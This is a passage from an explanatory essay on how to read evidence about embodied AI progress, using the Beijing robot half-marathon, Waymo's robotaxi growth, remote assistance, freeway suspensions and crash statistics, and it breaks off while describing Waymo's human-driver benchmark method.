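# Autonomous driving and robot competitions as evidence about the pace of embodied AI

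## Embodied AI and the evidence used to judge its progress

Embodied AI, or physical AI, is artificial intelligence that senses the physical world and acts in it through a machine such as a car, a robot arm or a humanoid robot. People mostly use the two names interchangeably. But *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that "embodied" tends to imply that the AI has its own body, while "physical" can also cover software that only reasons about the physical world.

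Much of the public argument about how fast embodied AI is progressing rests on driverless taxis and robot contests. In April 2026, a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing faster than the human record. The Nation (Thailand) wrote in *China's humanoid robots storm past runners in the Beijing race* (2026) that the event underlined "the pace of progress in the sector". Whether it did depends on what "pace" means and what the robot did, and describing either precisely requires some vocabulary.

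### How an embodied system works

VerWey lists five kinds of hardware that a robot needs: a structure, a power supply, computers, sensors, and actuators, which are the motors and joints that move it. A driverless car's sensors typically include cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

The software runs a loop many times a second. It takes the latest sensor readings, estimates what is around the machine and how it is moving, computes an action and sends it to the actuators. For example, a car may be following a cyclist who wobbles toward the middle of the lane. The cameras and lidar detect the shape, the software classifies it as a cyclist and predicts where the bicycle will be in two seconds, and the car brakes gently. When the cyclist straightens up a moment later, the software updates its prediction from the new readings and the car speeds up again.

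*Order to Adopt*, the 2026 autonomous vehicle rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), divides the "dynamic driving task" into steering, accelerating and braking, detecting and classifying objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. The list does not include choosing the destination, which the passenger does.

Many newer robot arms combine the middle steps of the loop in a single model. The AI company Anthropic describes "vision-language-action" policies, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output arm motions, without a separate planning program. Engineers usually train such models on demonstrations. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household tests for robots says that a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times and a model then learns from the recordings.

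Older automation mostly lacks the ability to correct errors. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI, describes a factory arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times, and a robot from the company SkildAI that puts wireless earphones into their charging case and straightens one if it goes in crooked. The welding arm is far more useful today, but only the earphone robot has to detect that something went wrong.

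### The basic terms

*Capability* is what a system can do at least sometimes under stated conditions. For example, opening a lock with a key is a capability of a robot that Physical Intelligence has shown doing it. *Reliability* is how often a system succeeds, or how long it runs between failures, under stated conditions. A DYNA Robotics machine folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate, or about five bad folds. According to Rivière and Denain, Physical Intelligence's robots averaged around 52% on the group of hard tasks that included using the key.

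A less impressive skill can be the more dependable one. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found a similar split between capability and reliability in software agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. Across 15 models, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which they defined as behaving the same way on repeated runs, coping with disturbances and indicating accurately when failure was likely. They scored the severity of failures separately because an average hides rare disasters. They tested no robots, so their results don't show how large the gap is in robots or self-driving vehicles, but capability and reliability still need to be measured separately there.

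*Deployment* is regular use for customers or in paid work, as opposed to a test or demonstration. One example is DYNA's robots, which folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. A humanoid from the company Figure sorted packages for an hour on camera, which was a demonstration regardless of how well it performed. For cars, California distinguishes deployment from testing partly by payment, since a company may not charge the public for rides in a test vehicle.

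The *operating domain* is the set of places, roads, weather and tasks for which a system is approved or designed. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International, provides the usual vocabulary for cars. It gives the example of a truck that carries parts, by day only, along set roads from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away. A perfect record on that route would not show how the truck handles snow or a city centre.

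The remaining terms describe human help or control. *Remote assistance* is advice or instructions from a distant human to a machine that otherwise controls itself. In SAE International's example, a car stops in front of an object in its lane, and a remote worker looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to go on. *Teleoperation* is direct control of a machine's movements by a distant human. Tesla's remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, the company told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey for the office's 2026 report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. SAE International avoids the word "teleoperation" because writers use it inconsistently. It prefers "remote driving", which it says "is not driving automation". A *disengagement* is a moment when a human takes over from an automated driving system or the system hands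 over control. For example, a test driver might grab the wheel because the car is drifting toward a parked van.

### Levels of driving automation

SAE International sorts driving features into six levels. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed and a Level 2 feature controls both, while the human watches the road throughout and corrects mistakes. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but a person must stay ready to take over when it sends an alert. A Level 4 system doesn't need a person to take over, because it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself if something breaks. It works only within its operating domain, while a Level 5 system doesn't have that limit.

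The most important distinction for judging progress is between a supervised driver aid (Level 2) and a car with nobody at the wheel (Level 4). A Level 2 car may travel a hundred miles without its driver touching the controls, but it is still a driver aid because the driver was responsible for catching any errors. The error-free trip is therefore a result for the car and driver together. A car's level describes how its manufacturer intended the human and the car to divide the work of driving, not how safe the car is. SAE International points out that nobody can determine the level just by watching the car.

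### Three meanings of fast progress

Someone who says that embodied AI is progressing fast may mean that machines can already do a lot, that they are improving quickly, or that they will soon be widely used.

A hypothetical case shows how capability, rate of improvement and commercial adoption can differ. Three firms make machines that load restaurant dishwashers, and restaurants will accept at most one broken plate in 500. The first firm's machine handles every kind of dish and breaks one plate in 1,000, the same as two years ago, but it costs as much as the rest of the kitchen and almost nobody buys it. The second firm's machine broke one plate in 5 two years ago and now breaks one in 50, which is still ten times the acceptable rate. If the trend holds, it will reach one in 500 in another two years. The third firm's machine loads only one shape of tray, breaks one plate in 600 and has not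 improved in years, but it is cheap, and a hotel chain has just ordered 5,000.

The first machine is the most capable, the second is improving fastest, and the third will be in wide use first. A journalist could fairly report any of them as fast progress.

Rivière and Denain report that robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers make up a market of about $10 billion, despite their "limited and narrow capabilities". Several household robots they examined could fold much of the ordinary laundry on camera, but none was in commercial use for the full range of it.

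### What makes a result evidence

An observation is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The size of the difference sets how far a reasonable person should move:

odds after the result = odds before it × (probability of the result if the claim is true ÷ probability of the result if the claim is false)

Suppose a company claims that its robot folds shirts correctly 95% of the time, and it releases a clip of one perfect fold. A robot that good would certainly produce such a clip in fifty takes, but a robot that succeeds one time in ten would also produce one with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. The likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1, so the clip is almost no evidence for the claim. Folding ten shirts in a row before an audience, with no second try, would be much stronger evidence. The 95% robot would manage that about 60%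 of the time, and a robot that succeeds on half its shirts would manage it about once in a thousand, which gives a ratio of roughly 600. This is why Rivière and Denain single out Figure's package-sorting video, which ran for an hour uncut, while most robot videos are short and heavily edited.

Retakes are one way to get a striking result without the ability it seems to prove. A hidden human helper is another, and so is an easy setting, or a gain that came from something other than better AI. Hence four questions to put to any result:

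1. What did the machine do by itself?
2. How often does it succeed?
3. How varied were the conditions?
4. What changed since the last result?

The Beijing half-marathon is a good place to try them, because the organisers published more than most.

About 40% of the robots in the Beijing half-marathon navigated the course themselves, and people steered the rest by remote control, according to the Associated Press (2026), in *Humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing, beating human half-marathon record*. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the organisers multiplied the remotely controlled robots' times by 1.2. A remotely controlled robot from the phone maker Honor finished first in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but the penalty raised its time to about 58 minutes, so the title went to a self-navigating Honor robot that took 50:26. Citing the 48-minute run as a feat of AI credits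 software with navigation that a person did.

It is harder to determine how much human help driverless taxis receive. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote staff whose advice the car may reject, with about 70 on duty for a fleet of 3,000. At one person for every 43 cars, the staff cannot be driving them all, but they could still be giving a good deal of help. All seven companies questioned by Senator Markey's office, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their staff step in.

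The share of starters that finish is a better measure of how often the robots succeed than the winning time, which is only the best result in the field. In the first race, in 2025, 6 of 21 starters finished, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). The 2026 field had more than 100 robots, and a larger field tends to produce a faster winner even if the typical robot is no better. But field size cannot explain much of the improvement. The winning time fell from 2:40:42 to 50:26, a factor of more than three, and two more self-navigating Honor robots finished in around 51 and 53 minutes, which would be unlikely if the winner had just had a lucky run.

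Conditions varied little because the race involved one task on one course on one day. Two months earlier, VerWey had written that humanoid robots could complete half-marathons and yet "struggle to independently navigate down a street". A fast time on a race course is little evidence that they can now navigate streets on their own.

Some of the improvement came from longer legs. An Honor engineer cited by PBS (2026) described a design modelled on outstanding human athletes, with legs about 95 centimetres long and a powerful liquid-cooling system. Better control software very probably helped too, but finishing times don't show how much each change contributed, and designers can gain speed from lengthening the legs more or less only once.

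The race is therefore strong evidence that the best humanoid robots now run very fast and that their running improved enormously in a year. It is weaker evidence about their AI. It provides almost no evidence about when humanoids will do useful work in homes, because a 50-minute half-marathon seems about as likely if that is three years away as if it is fifteen.

### Why driving and contests get cited so often

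Autonomous driving tests and robot competitions both happen in public, repeat, and produce numbers that anyone can compare. The Beijing race covers the same distance and is timed the same way every year, and the World Humanoid Robot Games also record robot performance in results tables. California DMV (2026) announced that companies with permits to test autonomous vehicles covered more than 9 million miles on the state's public roads in the year to November 2025. The department published the takeovers by their safety drivers alongside the mileage.

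Laboratory robotics has little to match this. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains why: testing a robot requires either a large simulation or real hardware, and with real hardware someone has to put everything back in place after each attempt. A language model can be tested on thousands of questions without that manual work.

In April 2026, California approved rules that end the reporting of disengagements, a convenient count but a poor measure. Under the old California Code of Regulations section, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, every company with a testing permit had to report its disengagements each year, which made it easy to rank companies by miles per disengagement. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the count included precautionary and routine takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights".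 A company that told its drivers to take over whenever they had any doubt would have looked worse than a less cautious company running the same software. Companies must now report the cases in which a test driver took over because the system had failed.

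## What the growth of driverless taxi services shows

Now that California has stopped collecting disengagement counts, the simplest public number to follow is how many people ride in driverless taxis. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest such service in the United States. It reported 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 in March 2026, and it aims to reach one million by the end of 2026.

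### How fast rides have grown

Going from 50,000 to 500,000 takes log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings. Over 22 months, that works out to one doubling about every seven months. But the pace was far from even:

| Period | Paid rides a week | Doubling time | Weekly rides added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to August 2024 | 50,000 to 100,000 | 3 months | 17,000 |
| August 2024 to April 2025 | 100,000 to 250,000 | 6 months | 19,000 |
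| April 2025 to March 2026 | 250,000 to 500,000 | 11 months | 23,000 |
| March to December 2026, if Waymo meets its target | 500,000 to 1,000,000 | 9 months | 56,000 |

The doubling time nearly quadrupled while the number of rides added each month rose only a little, so growth was much closer to linear than exponential. A straight line from the first announcement to the last would give 275,000 rides a week in April 2025, and steady doubling would give about 160,000. The actual number was 250,000. Forecasts depend heavily on which curve is used. By March 2027, the straight line reaches about 750,000 rides a week, and steady doubling reaches nearly 1.8 million.

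More recent evidence favours the line. In July, Alphabet's chief executive, Pichai (2026), discussed Waymo's newest vehicle in *Q2 2026 earnings call* but gave no ride count. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed data for the third quarter of 2026 from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid passenger services in the state. Waymo gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California in September, a record for the state and 50% more than a year earlier. At that rate, rides double in about 20 months. But the September figure was only 8% above the previous weekly peak, in April 2026.

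Waymo's national ride total for September can only be estimated roughly. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet, which total at least 3,600 cars, including more than 1,200 in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. About 2,100 of the cars are in California. The average California car therefore gave about 170 rides a week. If cars elsewhere were as busy, Waymo gave roughly 600,000 rides a week in total, compared with about 620,000 on the straight line.

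Herger asks in a headline whether Waymo gives four million trips a month, or about 930,000 a week. That looks too high, because with 357,000 of those rides in California, each car in other states would have to give around 55 rides a day, more than twice the California rate. So Waymo is very likely to miss its target of one million, unless its service in other cities grew enormously in the autumn.

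### Fleet size, money, permits and demand

Waymo had about 1,500 cars in spring 2025, when it gave 250,000 rides a week, and about 3,000 in early 2026, when it gave 500,000. That is about 167 rides per car per week in both periods, and the September estimate for California is almost the same. So practically all of the last doubling came from adding cars. The software may have improved a great deal over that year, but the growth in rides is weak evidence that it did.

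Expanding a driverless taxi service requires buying cars, and Waymo has had plenty of money to do it. It raised $16 billion in February 2026 and took out its first loan, for $5 billion, in October (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). The Alphabet division that contains Waymo and several other ventures lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Alphabet does not report Waymo's share separately, so the loss per ride is unknown, but investors are clearly paying for growth well ahead of any profit. A company with the same software and a tenth of the money would grow much more slowly.

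Regulators permit robotaxi services to expand in steps. In August 2026, the CPUC allowed Waymo to expand across the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and to enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). The area in Waymo's filings promptly grew from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298. Hubbard calls this "a statement of intent more than a measure of growth", since the filing does not disclose where the rides took place. Rides in California fell by 3% that quarter.

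Demand is harder to judge. Tens of thousands of people had signed up for access in Denver, San Diego and Tampa before Waymo opened there in September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), which suggests that riders were waiting for cars. Data from California suggest the opposite. Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles there in the third quarter than in the second, but the share of miles driven without a rider rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard offers several explanations, including that the fleet had outgrown its customers and that cars were preparing new territory. The data can't distinguish between them. If the fleet had outgrown its customers, even perfect self-driving software would not have produced many more rides that summer.

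The ride count is some evidence of capability, because a company can't keep adding cars if they drive badly. Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, also had money and permits, and in August 2023 California let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. That October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Within weeks, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding part of the footage. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

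Cruise's growth before the crash gave little warning of this. Growth in rides is therefore decent evidence that a service has so far stayed above the minimum safety that regulators and riders will accept, but poor evidence of how far above it the service is or how quickly its driving is improving. Crash rates are a better measure of how far above the minimum a service is, though measuring them takes an enormous number of miles.

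### Where the cars may drive

Compton counted 14 US cities with public Waymo rides at the start of September 2026, and Hong counted 15 at the end of October. Counts vary with how people divide metropolitan areas. For example, Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gives 13 operating areas in November. In February, when the service covered six metropolitan areas, Waymo said its new funding would help it enter more than 20 additional cities during the year. By October it had opened in about nine additional cities.

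The nine city openings are stronger evidence of capability than a thousand extra cars in San Francisco would be, because each city has its own road layouts, weather and driving habits. But Waymo maps each city in detail and tests there with staff aboard before opening, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the tenth city needed less of this preparation than the second.

Waymo may also serve only a small part of a city on the list. In the Bloomberg estimates that Herger reproduces, it served more than 860 square kilometres around San Francisco but only about 130 in Houston and 130 in Dallas, though both cities are much larger than that. The service areas are growing, however. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that Waymo added nearly 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometres) across five markets within a week in October.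 That is roughly a sixth of the total area on the Bloomberg list.

Freeways have been the hardest part of the operating domain to keep. Waymo began offering public freeway rides in November 2025 and eventually offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It suspended them in May 2026 after several cars drove into stretches closed for construction (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents. It resumed freeway rides in late July.

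The same failure recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The order applies only to California, but Waymo suspended freeway rides in all five areas. It still tests on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

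Waymo says that the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The DMV will lift its restriction once Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, but it has set no date for doing so. There was no sign by early December that it had done so.

The first suspension also suggests roughly how much a single restriction can reduce ridership. Rides in California fell from a peak of about 330,000 a week in April to about 288,000 in July and August, then jumped to 357,000 in September as freeway access returned. Part of the dip may have been an ordinary summer slowdown. Still, over those few months, the change in which roads the cars could use probably affected the number of rides more than any change in how they drove.

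The recurrence in November is better evidence about progress than the ride count. Waymo knew about the problem, had strong reasons to fix it, and took the cars off freeways for more than two months before putting them back. A construction closure is a temporary layout of cones, signs and workers that differs from site to site and may not be on any map, so a driver has to recognise a situation it has not met in quite that form before. The fix evidently did not solve the problem, though nobody outside Waymo can say how often the cars fail without a count of the closures they handled correctly.

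### How remote assistance works

Waymo's cars can also ask for help. Suppose a car turns into a street where a removal van blocks the lane and a man beside it is waving his arms. Roughly the following happens:

1. The software can't settle whether the street is closed or the man wants the car to go around. The car slows or stops and sends a question to a remote worker, along with live pictures from its cameras.
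2. The car keeps working on the problem. If the man steps aside and the way is clear, it may drive on before anyone answers.
3. The worker looks at the pictures and answers the question, or proposes a path around the van.
4. The software compares the answer with what the sensors detect and either uses it or rejects it. The car does all the steering and braking.
5. If the car remains stuck, Waymo can send someone to drive it away by hand.

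California's data partly show how often the cars need this kind of help. Hubbard reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides, or roughly one every 200 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the second quarter. By this measure, Waymo's cars did not become less dependent on help over six months in which they drove tens of millions of miles in the state.

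Remote staff probably help cars more often than the number of stops suggests. The California stops come to about 73 an hour, so the whole national fleet might produce around 130, or fewer than two an hour for each of the roughly 70 remote staff on duty. It seems likelier that these staff also handle many quick requests from cars that never stop than that a company keeps so many people waiting in case of a sudden rush.

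Older figures from Cruise show how widely measures of human support can vary. In November 2023, the New York Times reported that Cruise employed 1.5 operations workers for every car and that they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive at the time, replied that the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time. The 1.5 workers per car included people who did much more than provide remote assistance. Cruise said it had about one remote adviser for every 15 to 20 cars, compared with Waymo's one for every 43. In China, Pony.ai told investors in 2025 that one remote assistant covered about 20 cars and that it was aiming for 30.

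Ratios like these measure operating costs more directly than they measure progress in AI. A company can improve its ratio by making the cars need less help, by letting passengers wait longer for an answer, or by restricting the service to easier streets. A better ratio means better driving only if the waiting times and the operating domain stay the same, and companies seldom publish the waiting times.

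### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened about a third of San Francisco, including many of its traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company, but in some cases they first sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood waiting at intersections in already congested traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

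On a normal day, requests come from unrelated causes, such as a removal van in one street and a burst pipe in another, so they are spread out over time. If the 73 stops an hour in California occurred independently and at a steady rate, more than ten would fall in the same minute only once every few decades, and a team of 70 would almost never fall behind.

A power cut removes that independence, because every car meets the same problem in the same hour. In an invented example, 1,000 cars are driving in a city without power, and each reaches a signal that needs a remote worker's confirmation after every four minutes of driving. Seventy workers who take 30 seconds per request can answer 140 a minute, but the cars at first send 250. The queue grows until so many cars are waiting that the rest send only 140 a minute. By then, 560 cars are moving and 440 are stopped, each for about three minutes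 at a time. If each answer takes a full minute instead, 720 cars are stopped, each for about ten minutes. Any fleet with a fixed number of workers has a limit of this kind, and when requests exceed it, many cars stop at the same time even if each drives well enough on its own.

Shared software can also make many cars fail at once, even without a queue. Human drivers make different mistakes, so if one misreads a line of cones, the next will often get it right. But Waymo's cars all run much the same software, and the three that entered the closure on Route 101 appear to have made the same mistake in the same place. An average such as one stop per 200 miles doesn't show whether failures happen one at a time or all at once, although simultaneous failures are much worse for a city.

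Waymo said afterwards that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when the service was smaller. It planned to give the cars information about power cuts so that they would hesitate less at dark signals. If that works, the procedure was more at fault than the cars' driving ability, and the 7,000 crossings support that reading. But Waymo used the procedure because it had not been confident enough to let the cars decide alone.

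### Whether a car with remote help is driverless

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, objects that services like Waymo's are not the driverless cars that companies once promised. Around 2017, executives talked of cars that people could soon buy and that would go anywhere a person could drive, with no human involved. Today's services are taxi fleets that cover chosen parts of chosen cities and have people on call to help cars that get into trouble. Brooks thinks that calling this "driverless" quietly lowers the standard, and that forecasters who then count the old prediction as fulfilled are fooling themselves.

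Waymo replies that giving advice is not driving. Like a passenger who says "I think that road's closed," the remote worker offers information without touching the controls. SAE International's taxonomy supports this distinction, since a car can receive remote assistance and still count as Level 4.

Waymo and Brooks are partly answering different questions. Waymo is right that its software does the driving from one second to the next, which is the harder part technically and the part many people doubted a machine could do in city traffic. But the service as a whole still depends on human judgment, as Brooks argues, and December 2025 showed what happens when that judgment comes too slowly. Whether an old forecast has come true therefore depends mostly on its exact wording. Cars do now carry paying passengers across a city with nobody at the wheel, but they cannot yet drive anywhere without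 human help.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

Tesla's ride figures need the most careful reading because the level of human supervision has varied. When the service opened in Austin in June 2025, a Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car. In the San Francisco Bay Area, an employee sat in the driver's seat, because Tesla had no permit to carry the public there without one. As evidence, the Bay Area rides resembled Level 2 driving with a professional at the wheel. In January 2026, Tesla began giving some rides in Austin with no employee in the car. Those rides are comparable to Waymo's, but a total that combines all three kinds of ride is almost meaningless.

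Tesla is trying to reach full automation by improving the driver-assistance system it sells to ordinary customers. It argues that millions of customers' cars supply more varied data than any taxi fleet could, and that cars without lidar are cheaper to build in large numbers. Waymo, without naming Tesla, has called this route a "false summit" (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*).

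A smooth supervised ride in a Tesla is weak evidence that the car will soon be able to drive unsupervised. A driver aid that needs one correction every 1,000 miles would seem almost perfect to an owner who drives 1,000 miles a month. Waymo's California cars each cover about 170 miles a day. A fleet of 3,000 such cars with the same software as the driver aid and no driver would make more than 500 uncorrected errors every day. Most might be harmless, but the software would still need to improve by a factor of hundreds or thousands after its owners began to trust it. This doesn't prove that Tesla's approach can't work.

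Zoox, owned by Amazon, builds a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals, so nobody aboard can drive it. The company opened its service to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and in parts of San Francisco two months later. Rides were free at first, partly because US safety rules were written for cars with manual controls and Zoox needed a federal exemption to charge fares. Regulation and the pace of manufacturing kept the number of rides small in that period at least as much as driving ability did.

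The Chinese services are about as large as Waymo's or somewhat smaller. Baidu's Apollo Go said it was giving more than 250,000 rides a week with nobody at the wheel by the end of October 2025, a level Waymo had reached six months earlier. Pony.ai ended 2025 with nearly 1,200 driverless taxis and planned to have more than 3,000 by the end of 2026. WeRide had about 1,000 by early 2026 and also runs cars without a safety driver in Abu Dhabi. The companies reported these numbers themselves, without the detail on empty miles and remote stops that California requires.

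Several companies in two countries have now run driverless services, with different cars and in different traffic. For judging embodied AI, this matters more than the exact size of the services. If only Waymo had succeeded, the reason might be specific to Waymo, such as Alphabet's patience or the wide streets of Phoenix. Success by several companies makes it much more likely that the technology can generally support driverless city driving within a limited area, given enough money and preparation.

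## How many miles it takes to show that a car is reliable

Running a driverless taxi service shows that cars can drive themselves, but not how often they hurt people. Serious crashes are rare even among human drivers. In 2013, Americans drove about 92 million miles for every road death. A fleet with twice that death rate would have about an even chance of driving its first 30 million miles without killing anyone, so an early record without deaths is weak evidence of safety.

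### The zero-failure rule

Suppose that in each mile a car has a small probability r of being in a fatal crash. It gets through n miles without one with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, a fleet needs a clean record so long that a fleet with rate r would manage it only 5% of the time:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

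The rule works for any failure that happens at random. A restaurant that accepts one broken plate in 500 would need to see a dishwasher-loading robot handle about 1,500 plates without breaking any. The rule assumes that the risk stays the same, which is only roughly true of a robotaxi fleet because its software and operating domain keep changing.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to self-driving cars. The US death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate was no higher.

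A death doesn't make the demonstration impossible, but it lengthens the distance required. The same reasoning, with the Poisson distribution for counts of rare events, gives these figures:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving that it was better, which would take the same hundred cars 518 years. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing the technology.

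Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, nearly ten times as far as the fleet in that calculation. A large difference also takes far fewer miles to detect than a small one. A fleet with a true death rate 80% below the human rate would have about an 87% chance of reaching 578 million miles with two deaths or fewer. But Waymo could drive this far only because it was already carrying the public, so Kalra and Paddock were right that test driving could not have shown in advance how the cars' death rate compared with that of human drivers.

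### Fatal crashes involving Waymo cars

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance in the RAND calculation. That calculation assumes no deaths, but Waymo's cars were involved in two fatal crashes during that period and a third in August.

The first crash was in San Francisco in January 2025. An empty Waymo had stopped at a red light with another car behind it when a speeding SUV hit the line of vehicles, killing one person and injuring five. *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, concludes that Waymo was not at fault.

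*Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a Texas injury lawyer's account, describes the two later deaths. In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcycle struck the rear corner of a Waymo that had slowed to 8 miles per hour to turn right, and a second car then hit the rider. In Dallas, according to the police's preliminary account, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into the opposite lane, where he came into contact with an unoccupied Waymo. Reyes notes that nobody has formally established the cause of any of the three deaths. The available accounts mostly suggest that other drivers caused them, but some of the evidence about Tempe and Dallas comes from Waymo's reports.

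Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles. With so few deaths, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 2.7, or from about a twelfth of RAND's human rate to well over twice it. The comparison is also imperfect because the human rate covers every kind of road in the country and counts a death once even if three vehicles were in the crash, which biases the comparison somewhat against Waymo.

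Leaving out deaths that Waymo's cars did not cause would not show whether they have a lower death rate than human drivers either. If the correct count is zero, the zero-failure rule puts the upper limit on Waymo's rate at about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. But the human figure would then also have to exclude deaths in which a driver was blameless, which would lower it. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

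Waymo offers simulations as indirect evidence. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put Waymo's software in the place of each driver. The software avoided 100% of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. That is encouraging, but the method tests only the kinds of crash that humans have, so it would not reveal a fatal mistake that only software makes.

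### What the injury record shows

Injuries are common enough to give much firmer results. Waymo reports that its cars were in 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. For crashes causing any injury, it reports 841 fewer, a reduction of 82%.

The underlying counts follow from these figures. If 55 crashes are 94.8% of the expected number, the expected number is 55 ÷ 0.948, or about 58, and Waymo's cars were in about 3. An average of 8.8 crashes would produce three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and an average of 0.6 would produce three or more only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both limits by 58 gives a reduction of between 85% and 99%. The same steps work for the other outcomes, if one treats the human benchmark as exact:

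| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The rates by city imply that two of the three serious crashes happened around San Francisco and one around Phoenix, so two of them are probably the deaths in San Francisco and Tempe. The count could rise, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious from the police report and leaves its status as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. But even nine serious crashes would be a reduction of about 84%.

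City figures can be much weaker than they look. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, because its cars had none in any of them. The zero-failure rule shows how different these three results are:

| Area | Serious crashes expected | Observed | Limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 10 | 0 | at least 70% fewer than humans |
| Austin | 3.6 | 0 | at least 16% fewer |
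| Atlanta | 1.9 | 0 | up to 58% more |

Waymo's record is much better evidence that its cars are safe than that they are rapidly getting safer. An early study by Waymo researchers, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The company's cumulative reduction was 82% at 170 million, 220 million and 271 million miles. Over the roughly 50 million miles between the last two updates, human drivers would have had about 160 injury crashes and Waymo's cars had around 28, a reduction of about 83%.

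So the cars' advantage over human drivers has hardly changed while the distance driven has grown nearly fortyfold. Better software may have offset harder conditions, since Waymo added airports and new cities, and the early estimate was imprecise. But these percentages alone give no reason to think that Waymo's cars became much safer between 2023 and 2026.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

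Most of the dispute about these figures concerns the expected counts, which come from human crash records. Waymo's method has four main steps:

1. Take police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, and divide by the miles that such vehicles drove there. Leave out freeways.
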